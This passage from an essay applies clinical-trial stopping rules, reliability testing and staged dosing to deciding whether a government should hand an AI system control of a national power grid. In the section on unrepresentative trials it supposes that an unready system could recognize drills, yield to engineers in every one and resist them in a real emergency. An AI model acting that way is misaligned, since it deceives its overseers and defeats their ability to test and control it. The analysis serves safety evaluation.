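where *z* is now the current z-score and θ is the z-score the trial should reach at its end, on average, if the assumed effect is real. Take a trial with 85% power, for which θ is 3, and suppose the z-score is only 0.3 at the halfway point. If the treatment works as well as its designers originally hoped, the conditional power is 36%. If the remaining patients do only as well as those so far, θ is 0.42 and the conditional power is about 1%. Trialists commonly stop when the figure falls below 20%, so this trial would continue under the first assumption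 and stop under the second.

In LUME-Lung 2, a trial of the lung cancer drug nintedanib, that choice may have changed the outcome. With about half the planned events recorded, conditional power based on the current trend was 10%, and the monitoring committee recommended stopping enrolment. When the investigators analysed the data more than a year later, the drug had significantly slowed the disease (p = 0.0435). Ortega-Villa and colleagues calculate that conditional power under the original assumption had been 62%. Chance may have contributed to the reversal, and so may a change in who judged whether the cancer had progressed, from local investigators in the interim analysis to a central review in the final one.

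The current trend is too unstable to be a good basis for abandoning a trial. In a trial with 90% power and six looks, stopping whenever conditional power on the current trend falls below 20% raises the false-negative rate from 10% to 31%. If the committee instead calculates conditional power from the effect originally assumed, the rate cannot exceed 12.5%, however often it looks. But an AI developer that assumed a very large effect could keep testing a failing alignment approach for years, so somebody else should set the assumption.

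Li, Herrmann and Rauch (2020) complain in *Optimality criteria for futility stopping boundaries for group sequential designs* that researchers often choose futility thresholds arbitrarily. A common rule stops the trial if the one-sided p-value is above 0.5, meaning the treatment looks worse than the control. For a trial of pancreatic surgery with one look at the halfway point, they allowed at most a 5% chance of wrongly stopping and a loss of at most five percentage points of power. The best threshold under those limits was 0.22, so the trial could have stopped even if the new operation looked slightly better than the old one.

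Li and colleagues also explain that a binding futility rule lets designers relax the thresholds for benefit a little, because it ends some trials that would later have produced false positives. If investigators then ignore the rule, the false-positive rate rises above its limit. An AI developer whose approach looks futile may well carry on, so a government should calculate its thresholds for readiness as if no developer will stop for futility.

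### One myeloma trial under several rules

The choice of boundary can decide what happens to a trial even when the data barely differ. HOVON87 compared two drug combinations, one with thalidomide and one with lenalidomide, for newly diagnosed multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. The trial ended without a significant difference in how long patients lived before the disease progressed. The hazard ratio was 0.87 (95% confidence interval 0.72 to 1.04), meaning that at any given time patients on lenalidomide progressed or died at 87% of the rate of those on thalidomide.

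In *Adaptive designs in randomized clinical trials*, Seefat, van der Maas and colleagues (2025) replayed the trial as if it had used different stopping rules, with checks after 33% and 67% of the events each design needed. The table shows the second check.

| | O'Brien-Fleming | Pocock |
|---|---|---|
| Events the full design needs | 393 | 503 |
| Events at the second look | About 263 | About 335 |
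| Stop for futility if the hazard ratio is above | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Observed hazard ratio | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Decision | Continue | Stop for futility |

The two hazard ratios differ by 0.01. The disagreement arises partly because Pocock's design uses more of its allowed error early, which leads to abandoning the trial sooner. The looks also came at different times, because a design with Pocock's boundary needs more events in total to keep its power. Pocock's design is meant to be faster, but it would have stopped only 58 events before the other reached its planned end, and Seefat and colleagues describe the likely time saving as modest.

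At the first look, the hazard ratio was between 0.73 and 0.76, depending on the design, so lenalidomide seemed to slow progression by about a quarter. By the end, the estimated effect was about half as large. None of the boundaries would have stopped the trial for benefit on the early figure. They also did not account for side effects, which were milder on lenalidomide. Without an agreed boundary, a developer and a regulator arguing over these data could each have cited a respectable statistical method to support their position.

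### When nobody knows the total

Group sequential methods are easy to apply to software when the tester controls the amount of data. Zhou, Kroehl and colleagues (2024), in *An automated platform trial framework for A/B testing*, simulated a company showing different versions of a product to randomly chosen users. The company tried five new versions in turn, replacing the current version whenever a new one did significantly better. When no new version was really better, O'Brien and Fleming's boundary with three interim looks reduced the average number of users from about 276,000 to 210,000. But about 12% of the simulated series still ended with a new version in place, because the boundary limited the error in each comparison, not in the whole series. The AI evaluation method in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* also relies on a planned number of looks.

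A regional grid pilot also has a total, 52 weeks, but alignment research has none. Nobody knows how many experiments, or what kind, would settle whether a method can make a superintelligent system safe to empower, so nobody can say whether researchers have gathered 10% of the necessary information or 90%. The evidence also lacks a common unit. If one team has run a thousand simulated emergencies and another has worked out part of a model's internal reasoning, no variance formula puts the two on one scale. Conditional power has the same problem, because its formula also contains *t*.

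*Group sequential analysis of marked point processes* (2025), a paper on trials of plasma donation, lists ways to measure a trial's progress when its maximum information is unknown. Trialists can use the share of expected participants or measurements collected so far, or the share of the expected duration that has passed. A government could likewise announce a ten-year research programme and count each year as a tenth of the information. The required z-score would then fall as the years passed, even if researchers were learning nothing. By the end of the tenth year, the programme would have spent its whole error budget, leaving none for a later check if the question was still open.

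A developer could also lower its own threshold by understating the total number of tests it plans. Under the O'Brien-Fleming spending function, the threshold at the first look is 1.96/√*t*, where *t* is the fraction of planned tests completed. With the same data from 100 tests, a developer needs a z-score of 2.77 if it says the total will be 200, but 6.2 if it says 1,000.

### Wald's test and the fair game

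The test that Abraham Wald devised for wartime factories does not require the total number of trials to be fixed in advance. The tester states two hypotheses about the system, such as "not ready" and "ready", and starts a running score at 1. After each trial, the tester multiplies the score by the probability of the result if the system is ready, divided by its probability if the system is not ready. The score rises when a result favours readiness and falls when it counts against readiness. Testing continues until the score reaches a limit set in advance.

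The limit on the chance of false approval comes from Ville's inequality. A gambler who starts with one dollar, plays only fair games and cannot go into debt has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever having 1,000 dollars, however long she plays and however she decides when to stop. If the system is not ready, the running score behaves like her money, because each multiplication leaves it unchanged on average. A regulator who grants authority only when the score reaches 1,000 has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of approving an unready system, even when checking the score every minute for years.

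Wald's test is the oldest example of an anytime-valid test. Newer versions let the tester average the scores for several rival hypotheses instead of naming just one, and the average still behaves like money in a fair game. Laboratories can also combine their results by multiplying their scores. If one laboratory's trials give a score of 20 and a second laboratory's new trials of the same system give 50, the joint score is 1,000. The joint score is valid even if the second laboratory started work only because the first result looked promising.

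Auditors rarely know beforehand how many prompts or scenarios they will need, so anytime-valid tests suit AI audits, such as those in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*.

### A test with 764 drills

Suppose the regulator wants evidence that engineers can take the grid back in an emergency. Each drill simulates a different emergency and fails if the engineers need more than five minutes to recover the controls. The regulator will not accept a failure rate of 1% or more, and the developer claims a rate of 0.1%. Since premature approval would be much worse than delay, the regulator sets the error level at 0.001, which means the score must reach 1,000.

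A successful drill has a probability of 0.999 if the developer is right and 0.99 if the failure rate is exactly 1%. Each success therefore multiplies the score by

0.999/0.99 ≈ 1.00909.

The number of successes needed to turn 1 into 1,000 is

ln 1,000/ln 1.00909 ≈ 6.908/0.00905 ≈ 763.3,

so 764 drills without a failure are enough. A failed drill has a probability of 0.001 under the developer's claim and 0.01 under the other hypothesis, so it multiplies the score by 0.1. Recovering from that takes ln 10/0.00905, or about 254.4, further successes. Counting the failed drill itself, each failure adds about 255 drills, and a system with one failure needs 1,019 in all.

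The score is a fair game when the failure rate is 1%, because one drill multiplies it on average by 0.99 × (0.999/0.99) + 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.999 + 0.001 = 1. If the true failure rate is higher, the average is below 1 and false approval is even less likely.

The freedom to look at the results at any time adds fairly few drills. The test needs at least 764, whereas a regulator who promised to look only once, and to accept no failures, would need 688 for the same error level. Lowering the error level from 5% to 0.1% makes the requirement fifty times as strict but only a little more than doubles the minimum number of clean drills, from 332 to 764. If the developer's claim is true, the system has about a 47% chance of getting through the first 764 drills without a failure, and it will need about 1,025 drills on average to pass.

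Moderately good systems may never pass the test. The regulator would accept any failure rate below 1%, but the score tends to fall over time if the rate is above about 0.4%. A system with a rate of 0.5% has only about a 22% chance of ever passing. A regulator who wanted to give such systems a better chance could average the score for 0.1% with the score for 0.5%, but the best systems would then need more drills.

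Wald's test can also end in failure. Suppose the regulator accepts at most a 10% chance of rejecting a system that is as good as the developer claims. The lower limit is then a score of 0.1, which the system would reach by failing the first drill or by failing a second time within the first 256 drills. This limit serves as a futility boundary without requiring an estimate of how much of the evidence is still to come.

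The drills would have to be far more frequent than the pilot's. Running 764 of them would take almost 64 years at one a month, the rate in the draft criterion, but just over a year at two a day. Testing for failures much rarer than 1 in 100 would take far longer.

### Which boundary suits a readiness claim

For a pilot with a fixed length, O'Brien and Fleming's boundary fits a readiness claim better than Pocock's. With five looks, Pocock's boundary uses almost a third of the error budget at the first one. In the grid pilot, that look would come after about ten weeks, when the system might not have run through a winter or dealt with the results of its own maintenance decisions. Some failures take time to appear however large the early sample is, and a high early threshold makes it harder to declare the system ready before they do. HOVON87's early result, which later faded, is a milder example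 of the same problem.

The best argument for Pocock's boundary is that delay can cause deaths. Anyone who shares Bostrom's view of the daily death toll would want the earliest defensible stop, and under a revocable grant the engineers could reverse a mistake. But the people who would benefit from a quick decision would also be harmed if an early lucky run led the government to hand over the grid. The draft criterion is an extreme version of O'Brien and Fleming's boundary, since it spends none of the allowed false-positive rate until the end of the year. A government that wanted interim checks could use O'Brien and Fleming's boundary for granting authority and a much looser one for taking the system out of the pilot. Haybittle and Peto's boundary would be a reasonable second choice, since a minister or a journalist could check whether a system had met it without knowing any statistics.

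An anytime-valid test is better when evidence accumulates without a planned end. A system cannot pass on a short lucky run, because even a perfect record takes 764 drills to reach the limit. The regulator should still fix the two failure rates, the error level and the definition of a failure before the first drill.

### When the trials are unrepresentative

These calculations assume that the drills are independent and resemble the emergencies the system will face. No boundary can correct for drills that don't resemble those emergencies. Suppose 2% of real emergencies are of a kind the designers didn't think to simulate, and the engineers couldn't recover the controls in any of them. The true failure rate would be at least 2%, twice the regulator's limit, but the system could pass all 764 drills. Raising the required score from 1,000 to a million would add more drills, but they would still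 omit these emergencies.

Repeating drills causes a similar error. If the 764 drills cover only about 76 different emergencies, each run ten times with trivial changes, they may contain little more information than 76 drills. A tester who multiplied all 764 results together would report a score of 1,000, whereas the score from 76 successes is about 2. The designers therefore need to draw emergencies at random from a wide and realistic range, and count near-copies as one.

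Ville's inequality limits false approvals only if an unready system can be expected to fail at least 1% of the drills, because those failures pull the score back down. An unready system that recognizes drills could let the engineers take over in every drill and still resist them in a real emergency. Each drill would then multiply its score by 1.009, and it would be certain to be approved.

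## How much testing a grant of authority would need

The 764 drills could rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100. A system that makes a thousand decisions a day about a national grid has to fail far less often than that if one wrong decision could black out the country. Ruling out a lower failure rate takes proportionally more testing. When testers have seen no failures, a simple formula gives the amount of testing needed.

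### The rule of three

Suppose each decision has the same probability *p* of causing a national blackout, whatever happened before it. The probability of *n* decisions without a blackout is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on *p* is the value that would make so clean a record only 5% likely:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −2.996. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so the limit is about 3/*n*, which is known as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons, some of whom claimed their keyhole operations had no complications. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without cutting a bile duct can rule out only rates above about 3%.

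For the grid, a limit of one blackout per million decisions requires testing about 3 million decisions without a blackout, which takes 8.2 years at 1,000 a day. A single blackout during testing would raise the total to about 4.7 million decisions, or 13 years.

At 1,000 decisions a day, a system exactly at the limit of one blackout per million decisions would black out the country every 1,000 days on average. To be 95% confident that a system had at least a 90% chance of running for 50 years without a blackout, a government would need to see it run for about 1,400 years without one.

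### Why testing alone falls short

Two papers of 1993 made this argument about software in aircraft and nuclear plants. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what we can predict about a program that has run for a time *t* without failing. If we start out knowing nothing about its failure rate, the probability that it will run for a further time *s* is

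*t*/(*t* + *s*).

When *s* equals *t*, the probability is one half. Eight years on the grid without a failure would therefore give only an even chance of eight more. Civil aviation requires fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. An even chance of going a billion hours without one requires a test of a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

Butler and Finelli came to the same conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Testers running one copy would wait more than 1.1 million years, on average, to see a failure, and even with 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years.

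Finding and fixing faults doesn't shorten the required testing enough. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a command-and-control system whose developers repaired it after each failure. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so the ones that remain rarely cause failures. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault.

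Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for slow systems that testers can run fast. If a system receives one input a day in use but can process each one in a tenth of a second, the million-year test would take only 16 months. The grid system might qualify, since a simulator that ran ten decisions a second would get through 3 million in three and a half days. But Littlewood and Strigini (2011) point out in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that testers would then have to trust that the simulator behaves like the real world and detects failures.

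### What prior evidence can add

Aviation authorities require more than test results to approve flight software. Engineers also study how the software works and check that its design meets its requirements, which gives them some confidence before testing starts. According to *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024), someone who is already 95% sure that a system has no faults can expect about 10*n* more clean hours after *n* clean hours of testing, rather than just *n*.

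Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, worked out how much testing such confidence can save. Let θ be the assessor's confidence, before testing, that the failure rate is no higher than a target ε. The assessor wants to be 95% sure that the rate is below a looser limit *p*. If there are no failures, the number of trials needed is approximately

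*n* = ln[19(1 − θ)/θ]/(*p* − ε).

The 19 comes from 95% being equivalent to odds of 19 to 1. The formula is cautious because it assumes that any system that misses the target only just misses it, which is the hardest kind of failure for tests to detect. In an example about driverless cars, the conventional calculation requires 275 million miles without a death to show that they are as safe as human drivers. An assessor who is already 90% sure that they are a hundred times safer needs only 69 million miles, while one who is 10% sure needs 476 million.

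Suppose the grid system's designers aimed for one blackout in 100 million decisions, and the government wants to show that the rate is below one in a million. If the government is 90% confident beforehand that the designers succeeded, it needs about 2 years without a blackout instead of 8.2. At 50% confidence it needs about 8 years, and at 10% about 14. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako, 2025) extends this kind of worst-case reasoning to the chance that software will run without failure in future.

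Prior confidence only helps if it is justified. Bloomfield and Rushby base theirs on a near-complete understanding of how a system works, which they consider infeasible for today's AI because its behaviour comes from training, not from a design people can inspect. Littlewood and Strigini note that a mathematical proof can contain errors, and that it covers a formal description of the product and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones. A developer's good record is weaker evidence still. If a method has produced *n* successful systems out of *n*, someone who started with no opinion of it should give the next one a success probability of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which is only 91% after nine successes.

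The system must also stay the same, or close to it. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* warns that developers may update a driverless car's software so often that the testing becomes infeasible. Correlation between tests is another problem. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that if prior evidence is weak and the tests may be correlated, a cautious assessor can lose confidence as clean results accumulate. We would expect a very long clean run from a safe system, but also from an unsafe one that keeps meeting the same easy case.

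Assessors can also be too pessimistic. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that they should use everything they know, because a deliberately pessimistic estimate can backfire when later decisions rely on it. If a government mistook the upper limit on the grid system's blackout rate, one in a million decisions, for the actual rate, it might keep a much more dangerous human-run system in place.

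Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to surround the AI with simpler devices that engineers can fully check. In a power grid, for example, a conventional circuit could block any command that would overload a line. This would justify more confidence in the grid as a whole, even if nobody understood the AI. But such a guard protects only against dangers its designers foresaw. A superintelligent system might find a harmful sequence of commands that the guard would allow one by one.

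### The problem of a single case

Clinical trials work because researchers observe many similar patients and the results arrive before most people take the drug. If a new drug kills one person in 50, a trial of 1,000 people will probably reveal it in time to keep the drug from millions of others.

An irrevocable grant of authority happens once. Three million clean decisions are a lot of evidence about operating switches, but none of them shows what the system does after people have lost the power to remove it. If nine countries had made the same grant and all had gone well, the (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) formula would give the tenth a 91% chance of going well. That would be too high, because the nine would probably have used closely related systems, which could share a flaw, and ten good years in each would be little evidence about the fiftieth.

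The worst outcome would also remove the chance to learn from it, because nobody could take back an irrevocable grant of authority the way doctors could stop prescribing the drugs after CAST. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend learning from failures when some failures are acceptable, but say that this does not apply directly to irreversible risks. For those risks, they suggest watching for near misses so that people can impose controls before a system reaches a critical stage.

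People sometimes have to judge a single case without a track record. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists used calculations from known physics to rule out the possibility that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Nobody has a theory of superintelligent systems that would support a similar calculation.

### Small first doses

Drug researchers face a milder version of this problem when they first give a new drug to people, and they deal with it by limiting how much can go wrong. A phase 1 trial tests safety in a few volunteers, phase 2 looks for the right dose and signs of benefit in patients, and phase 3 is a large randomized comparison. In phase 1, researchers usually start with a very low dose and raise it only after people have taken the lower dose safely.

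Dose escalation relies on weak evidence. In a common design for cancer drugs, three patients receive each dose, and researchers raise the dose if none of them has a serious reaction. Three patients are too few for the rule of three, but by the exact formula, this result rules out only reaction rates above 63%, with 95% confidence. Researchers accept so little evidence because the next step is small, affects few people and can be stopped at once.

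A 2006 trial in London showed that the timing of first doses matters as much as their size. TGN1412 was an antibody designed to stimulate the immune system, and animal studies had found no toxic effects. The planned starting dose was one five-hundredth of a dose that had caused no observed harm in monkeys. *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006), written by doctors who treated the volunteers, reports that eight healthy men received infusions ten minutes apart, six of the drug and two of a placebo. Headaches began 50 to 90 minutes after infusion. Within 16 hours all six men on the drug were critically ill, with failing lungs and kidneys. All survived, although two needed intensive organ support for 8 and 16 days.

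Most of the men had received their infusions before the first could have felt ill. Waiting two hours after the first infusion would probably have spared five of the six. Outsourcing-Pharma's *Northwick trial tragedy* (2007) reports that an official inquiry said the staff should have dosed the volunteers one at a time and observed each one afterward. Researchers now often give a new drug to one volunteer first and wait before treating the rest, a practice called sentinel dosing.

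The wait has to be longer than the harm takes to appear. For TGN1412, an hour or two would have been enough, but in the EARLY trial cognitive decline took up to three months to show up. If an AI running a power grid neglected maintenance, the damage might not be visible for years.

### Authority in stages

A government could grant authority in the same way. Each stage would give the system a little more power and provide evidence about the next. This is the most promising answer to the problem of the single case, because it replaces one large decision with several smaller ones. The table lists stages for the grid.

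| Stage | Power granted | Evidence it yields | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Silent running | None: the engineers don't see its choices | How its choices compare with theirs, and how it handles simulated emergencies | Switch it off |
| 2. Advice | It recommends, and an engineer approves each command | How often engineers overrule it, and who turns out to be right | Ignore it |
| 3. One district, for a few hours at a time | Control of a few thousand homes | What its own commands do to real equipment | Engineers on shift take over within five minutes |
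| 4. One region, in randomly chosen weeks | Control of the region during those weeks | Customer-hours without power compared with the engineers' weeks, and any misconduct | Engineers take over, as they practise monthly without notice |
| 5. The whole country, one year at a time | Control of the national grid | How it handles national storms, faults that spread between regions, and its own maintenance decisions | Its authority lapses unless the regulator renews it, and engineers stay on shift |
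| 6. The whole country, permanently | Control that nobody else can take back | How it behaves when nobody can replace it | None |

Stage 3 should start with one district, followed by a long pause before any other district joins, as in sentinel dosing. Stage 4 is the pilot in the draft criterion, and stage 5 is the revocable grant.

Bloomfield and Rushby describe a similar method in engineering, called bootstrapping. A new aircraft system may have to fly safely for a billion hours over its lifetime, but for only about 100,000 in its first year, when few copies are in use. With strong prior confidence, 10,000 hours of failure-free testing can justify that first year, and each year without failure then helps to justify the next. The safety engineer Philip Koopman objects that early users bear more risk than later ones. Bloomfield and Rushby agree, but think the difference is acceptable if the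 early risk is tolerable. On the grid, someone would still have to decide which district takes that early risk.

Bootstrapping also depends on people investigating failures and acting on them. US regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX from 2019 to 2020 after fatal crashes. They could do so because airlines had other aircraft and pilots to fly them.

### When one stage does not resemble the next

Zhao and colleagues calculated how much more testing assessors need when they move from one setting to another. Suppose a driverless car has completed the 69 million clean miles that show it to be as safe as a human driver in one city. If its assessors are 99% sure that it will be no more dangerous in a second city, they need about 19 million more clean miles there. If they are only 80% sure, they need about 170 million. The same figures apply to a new version of the software. More testing in the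 first city helps only up to a point, because a very good record there starts to be evidence that the car is unusually safe in that city rather than safe everywhere.

The first five stages on the grid differ enough to cause some of this doubt. A system that runs one region well has not had to deal with a fault that spreads across several. But at each of these stages the regulator can collect new evidence before going further, and go back a stage if the evidence is bad.

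At stage 6 the regulator has to decide before collecting any evidence from that stage. The method of Zhao and colleagues shows how much this matters. Let θ again be the prior confidence that the system meets its target while engineers can remove it, and let φ be the prior confidence that it is no more dangerous once they can't. If there is no testing in the second setting, the confidence that an assessor can guarantee never reaches

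(φ + θ − 1)/θ,

however long the clean record in the first. With θ at 90% and φ at 80%, this ceiling is 78%. To be 95% sure that the permanent grant is safe enough, the assessor would need φ to be above 95.5% from the start.

More years at stage 5 would not raise φ much, because the engineers are present throughout. Better evidence might come from understanding the system's inner workings well enough to know why it behaves as it does. Without that understanding, the staged approach supports the first five grants of authority but adds almost no support for the last.

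### Never taking the last step

A government could stop at stage 5 and renew the system's authority every year for as long as things went well. A good record can justify another year of authority but not a permanent grant. Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a system that has gone ten years without a failure has a 10/11, or 91%, chance of going one more. Its chance of going 50 more is only 17%, and for an unlimited period the chance falls to zero.

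Under the earlier limits, the chance that the system is unsafe can be at most 17% for the revocable grant and 0.4% for the irrevocable one. If "unsafe" means that the system will fail during the period of the grant, five years without a failure are enough to justify a one-year renewal, but a permanent grant judged over 50 years would need about 12,500 such years.

The formula assumes that every system fails eventually. Someone with good reason to think that a system has no dangerous faults could be confident about it over any period. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) distinguish this "probability of perfection" from evidence of a low failure rate. A permanent grant needs evidence that the system has no dangerous faults, and the system would also have to stay free of them as the grid, the climate and the country's needs changed.

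Stopping at stage 5 has relatively small drawbacks on the grid. The country would have to pay engineers who rarely touched the controls, and it would lose some power during the practice takeovers. A permanent grant would stop a corrupt future government from seizing the grid for its own ends, but it would also stop an honest one from correcting a mistake.

The more serious objection is that dependence could make the grant irrevocable without anyone deciding to. People could gradually lose the skills to run the grid, or the system could change the grid itself. Over ten years it might connect millions of home batteries and small generators and balance them second by second, which no team of engineers could do by hand. Even engineers who had kept all their old skills would then be trained for a grid that no longer existed. The regulator could still refuse to renew the system's authority, but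 doing so would cause blackouts.

To guard against this, the regulator could make every renewal conditional on engineers still being able to run the grid without the system. Five-minute takeovers show that engineers can take control, but not that they can run the grid for a month. Engineers should therefore run and maintain each region for several weeks at least once a year, supplying power to a reliability standard fixed in advance. If they failed in a region, the system would have to return that region to a design they could manage before the regulator renewed its authority there. The regulator would need to act on the first failed exercise, while engineers elsewhere could still help to run the region.

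## How data monitoring committees work in trials

In most large trials, the data monitoring committee compares the results with the boundary at each check. Its members are almost the only people who can see which treatment is doing better.

Official rules leave much to the sponsor, the company or institution responsible for the trial. US regulations require a committee only for certain emergency research, according to Hall Render's *Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024). For other trials, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) offers non-binding advice in its *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006). The FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024) will replace that guidance once final, but was still a draft in July 2026.

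The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and drug companies agree common standards, adopted a new edition of its guideline on good clinical practice, E6(R3), in January 2025. The guideline lets the sponsor decide whether to set up a data monitoring committee. In June 2025, ICH released a draft guideline, E20, on adaptive trials, whose design can change in response to interim results, for example by dropping a dose. More decisions in these trials therefore depend on data that the sponsor should not see.

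### From appointment to recommendation

The sponsor usually appoints the monitoring committee's members or leaves the choice to the steering committee, which leads the study. According to *Safety Monitoring in Clinical Trials*, a typical monitoring committee has doctors from the relevant specialty and at least one biostatistician, and may include an ethicist or a lawyer. Sizes vary widely. Three experts monitored the HIV trial in *Physician-delivered motivational interviewing to improve adherence and retention in care*, while 16 people sat on the board of the Coronary Drug Project, a large American trial of heart drugs.

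Candidates for a data monitoring committee have to disclose their conflicts of interest. King & Spalding's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Use of Data Monitoring Committees* (2024) notes that the FDA recommends screening for intellectual conflicts as well as financial ones. A researcher who has spent a career arguing that a drug works may resist bad news about it as much as a shareholder would. Screening can't remove every tie, because the sponsor often chooses and pays the members.

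The members then agree on a charter, which sets out how often they will meet, how many must attend, what the reports will contain and what they may recommend. *Data Monitoring for the Chinese Clinical Trials of Remdesivir* describes a five-member committee that approved its charter at its first meeting, on 12 February 2020, about a week after the trials began. The HIV trial's monitors agreed on their stopping guidelines and voting procedure before they looked at any data. A committee of four, like the one in *Post-exposure prophylaxis against SARS-CoV-2 in close contacts of confirmed COVID-19 cases (CORIPREV)*, can split evenly, so its charter should also specify what happens after a tie.

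A meeting starts with an open session, in which the sponsor and the monitoring committee discuss matters such as enrolment and missing data. The sponsor's staff then leave, and an independent statistician presents the results for each treatment group in a closed session. This statistician doesn't work for the sponsor's trial team or the steering committee, and isn't the biostatistician who sits on the monitoring committee. Members discuss the results, usually try to reach a consensus and vote if they can't. They then send the sponsor a recommendation to continue, modify or stop the trial, normally without the figures behind it.

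The table shows who sees what in a typical double-blind trial.

| Person or group | What they see while the trial is running |
|---|---|
| Participants and their doctors | The participant's own progress, but not which treatment they are getting |
| Sponsor and steering committee | Enrolment, data quality and combined totals, but no outcomes by group |
| Reviewers who decide whether an event counts towards the endpoint | Individual case records with the treatment hidden |
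| Independent statistician | Everything, including outcomes by group |
| Monitoring committee | Outcomes by group |

According to Clinical Leader (2024), the FDA's draft would have a separate group judge individual events, because committee members may already know which treatment is ahead, and that could sway them on doubtful cases.

Sponsors stay out of the closed session for a similar reason. Suppose a company learned halfway through that its drug was not reducing deaths but seemed to reduce hospital stays. It could propose hospital stays as the new primary endpoint and give a respectable medical reason. Leaked results can also damage a trial that nobody tries to manipulate. Doctors may stop enrolling patients once they hear that one treatment is ahead, even if the lead is due to chance.

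Even a recommendation to continue reveals something about the interim results. If the committee always followed its boundaries, the sponsor could infer that the result lay between the limits for benefit and futility. Some committees share results with each other. The committee for CORIPREV, a trial of preventive treatment for people exposed to Covid, planned to exchange confidential reports with committees monitoring similar trials, so that each could judge safety from more data.

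This kind of secrecy would be impossible in the grid pilot. The developer would know how its system was doing, because a public draw decides who runs the region each week and everyone there notices a blackout. The draft criterion therefore has to rely on other protections, such as restarting the pilot whenever the developer changes the system.

### An adviser that sponsors rarely ignore

In most trials the committee only advises, and the sponsor decides. In practice, a sponsor has little basis for rejecting the advice, because only the committee has seen the interim results. Stanev (2015), in *Data and Safety Monitoring Board and the Ratio Decidendi of the Trial*, describes the committee as having an "information monopoly" over interim analyses.

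Other institutions add to the committee's influence. A regulator can halt a trial that continues after a warning of harm, or give its results less weight when deciding on approval. Hospital ethics boards can withdraw their permission. A journal's reviewers may ask why a trial stopped when it did, although Stanev says authors mostly ignore the guidelines on reporting interim decisions. Committee members can also resign, which would alarm everyone involved.

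Sponsors therefore usually act quickly on a serious recommendation, as the CAST investigators did when they dropped two drugs within weeks of the board's review. But the board cannot force a sponsor to comply, and one willing to accept the consequences can continue the trial.

### A benefit too large to believe

In the 1990s Britain's Medical Research Council ran AML12, a trial for people with acute myeloid leukaemia, a fast-growing blood cancer. Part of the trial compared four courses of chemotherapy with five. *Be sceptical about unexpected large apparent treatment effects* (2003) reports that the monitoring committee reviewed the results twice in 1998, and both times the fifth course seemed to save a great many lives.

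| Analysis | Hazard ratio for death, five courses against four | 95% confidence interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First review, 1998 | 0.47 | 0.29 to 0.77 | 0.003 |
| Second review, 1998 | 0.55 | 0.38 to 0.80 | 0.002 |
| Later analysis of 1,078 patients | 1.09 | 0.87 to 1.37 | 0.4 |

At the first review, patients assigned to five courses of intensive chemotherapy were dying at less than half the rate of those assigned to four. The committee did not believe the result because its members thought it medically implausible that one more course could do so much. They let the trial continue, and the benefit disappeared. Investigators looked for an explanation, such as a change in the kind of patients who joined, and found none, which leaves chance as the most likely cause. The next trial in the series repeated the comparison, and the two trials together, with more than 1,300 patients assigned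 to four or five courses, showed no benefit from the fifth.

If the committee had stopped the comparison in 1998, doctors would probably have given future patients an extra course of toxic treatment with no benefit. *Be sceptical about unexpected large apparent treatment effects* concludes that trials should not use a predetermined p-value as a fixed stopping rule, and that committees should also consider whether an effect is medically plausible.

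Some fixed rules would have reached the same decision as the committee, so the figures support a narrower conclusion. Pocock's boundary for five looks would have stopped the comparison at the first review. Haybittle and Peto's would have stopped it at the second if the threshold was a z-score of 3, but not if it was a p-value of 0.001. The confidence intervals imply that the second review had about 37% as much information as the later analysis. If that later analysis had been the planned end, O'Brien and Fleming's boundary would have required a z-score of about 3.2 at the second review, slightly more than the 3.1 observed.

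A committee could also write down its doubts in advance, as a sceptical prior. Suppose the members had agreed that the fifth course was as likely to do harm as good, with only a 5% chance of cutting the death rate by a fifth or more. Combining that prior with the second review reduces the estimated benefit from 45% to about 18%, but still leaves a 97% probability that the fifth course helped. Scepticism about the size of an effect is therefore not always enough to justify continuing a trial. The committee must also have wanted very strong evidence before it changed how doctors treated the disease.

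### AstraZeneca and the 79% figure

Committees work in private, so outsiders seldom see their disagreements with sponsors, but one between AstraZeneca and its monitoring board became world news in March 2021. The company was testing its Covid vaccine in a trial of 32,449 people in the United States, Chile and Peru, two thirds of whom received the vaccine. The trial's plan called for an interim analysis after at least 75 confirmed cases of illness and a primary analysis after at least 150. The US National Institutes of Health had appointed the board, whose 11 members also oversaw trials of the other major vaccines the government was supporting.

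The Nation Thailand's *AstraZeneca used 'outdated and potentially misleading' data* (2021) describes what led up to the dispute. The board first saw data up to 17 February, which showed an efficacy of 79%, meaning vaccinated people were 79% less likely to fall ill. It considered this figure "unstable" because reviewers had yet to decide whether many possible cases were really Covid. By a later meeting, the data ran to 16 March and showed an efficacy of 75%. The board advised releasing the data to the company but strongly recommended reviewing 33 unresolved cases, which could lower the figure to 69%.

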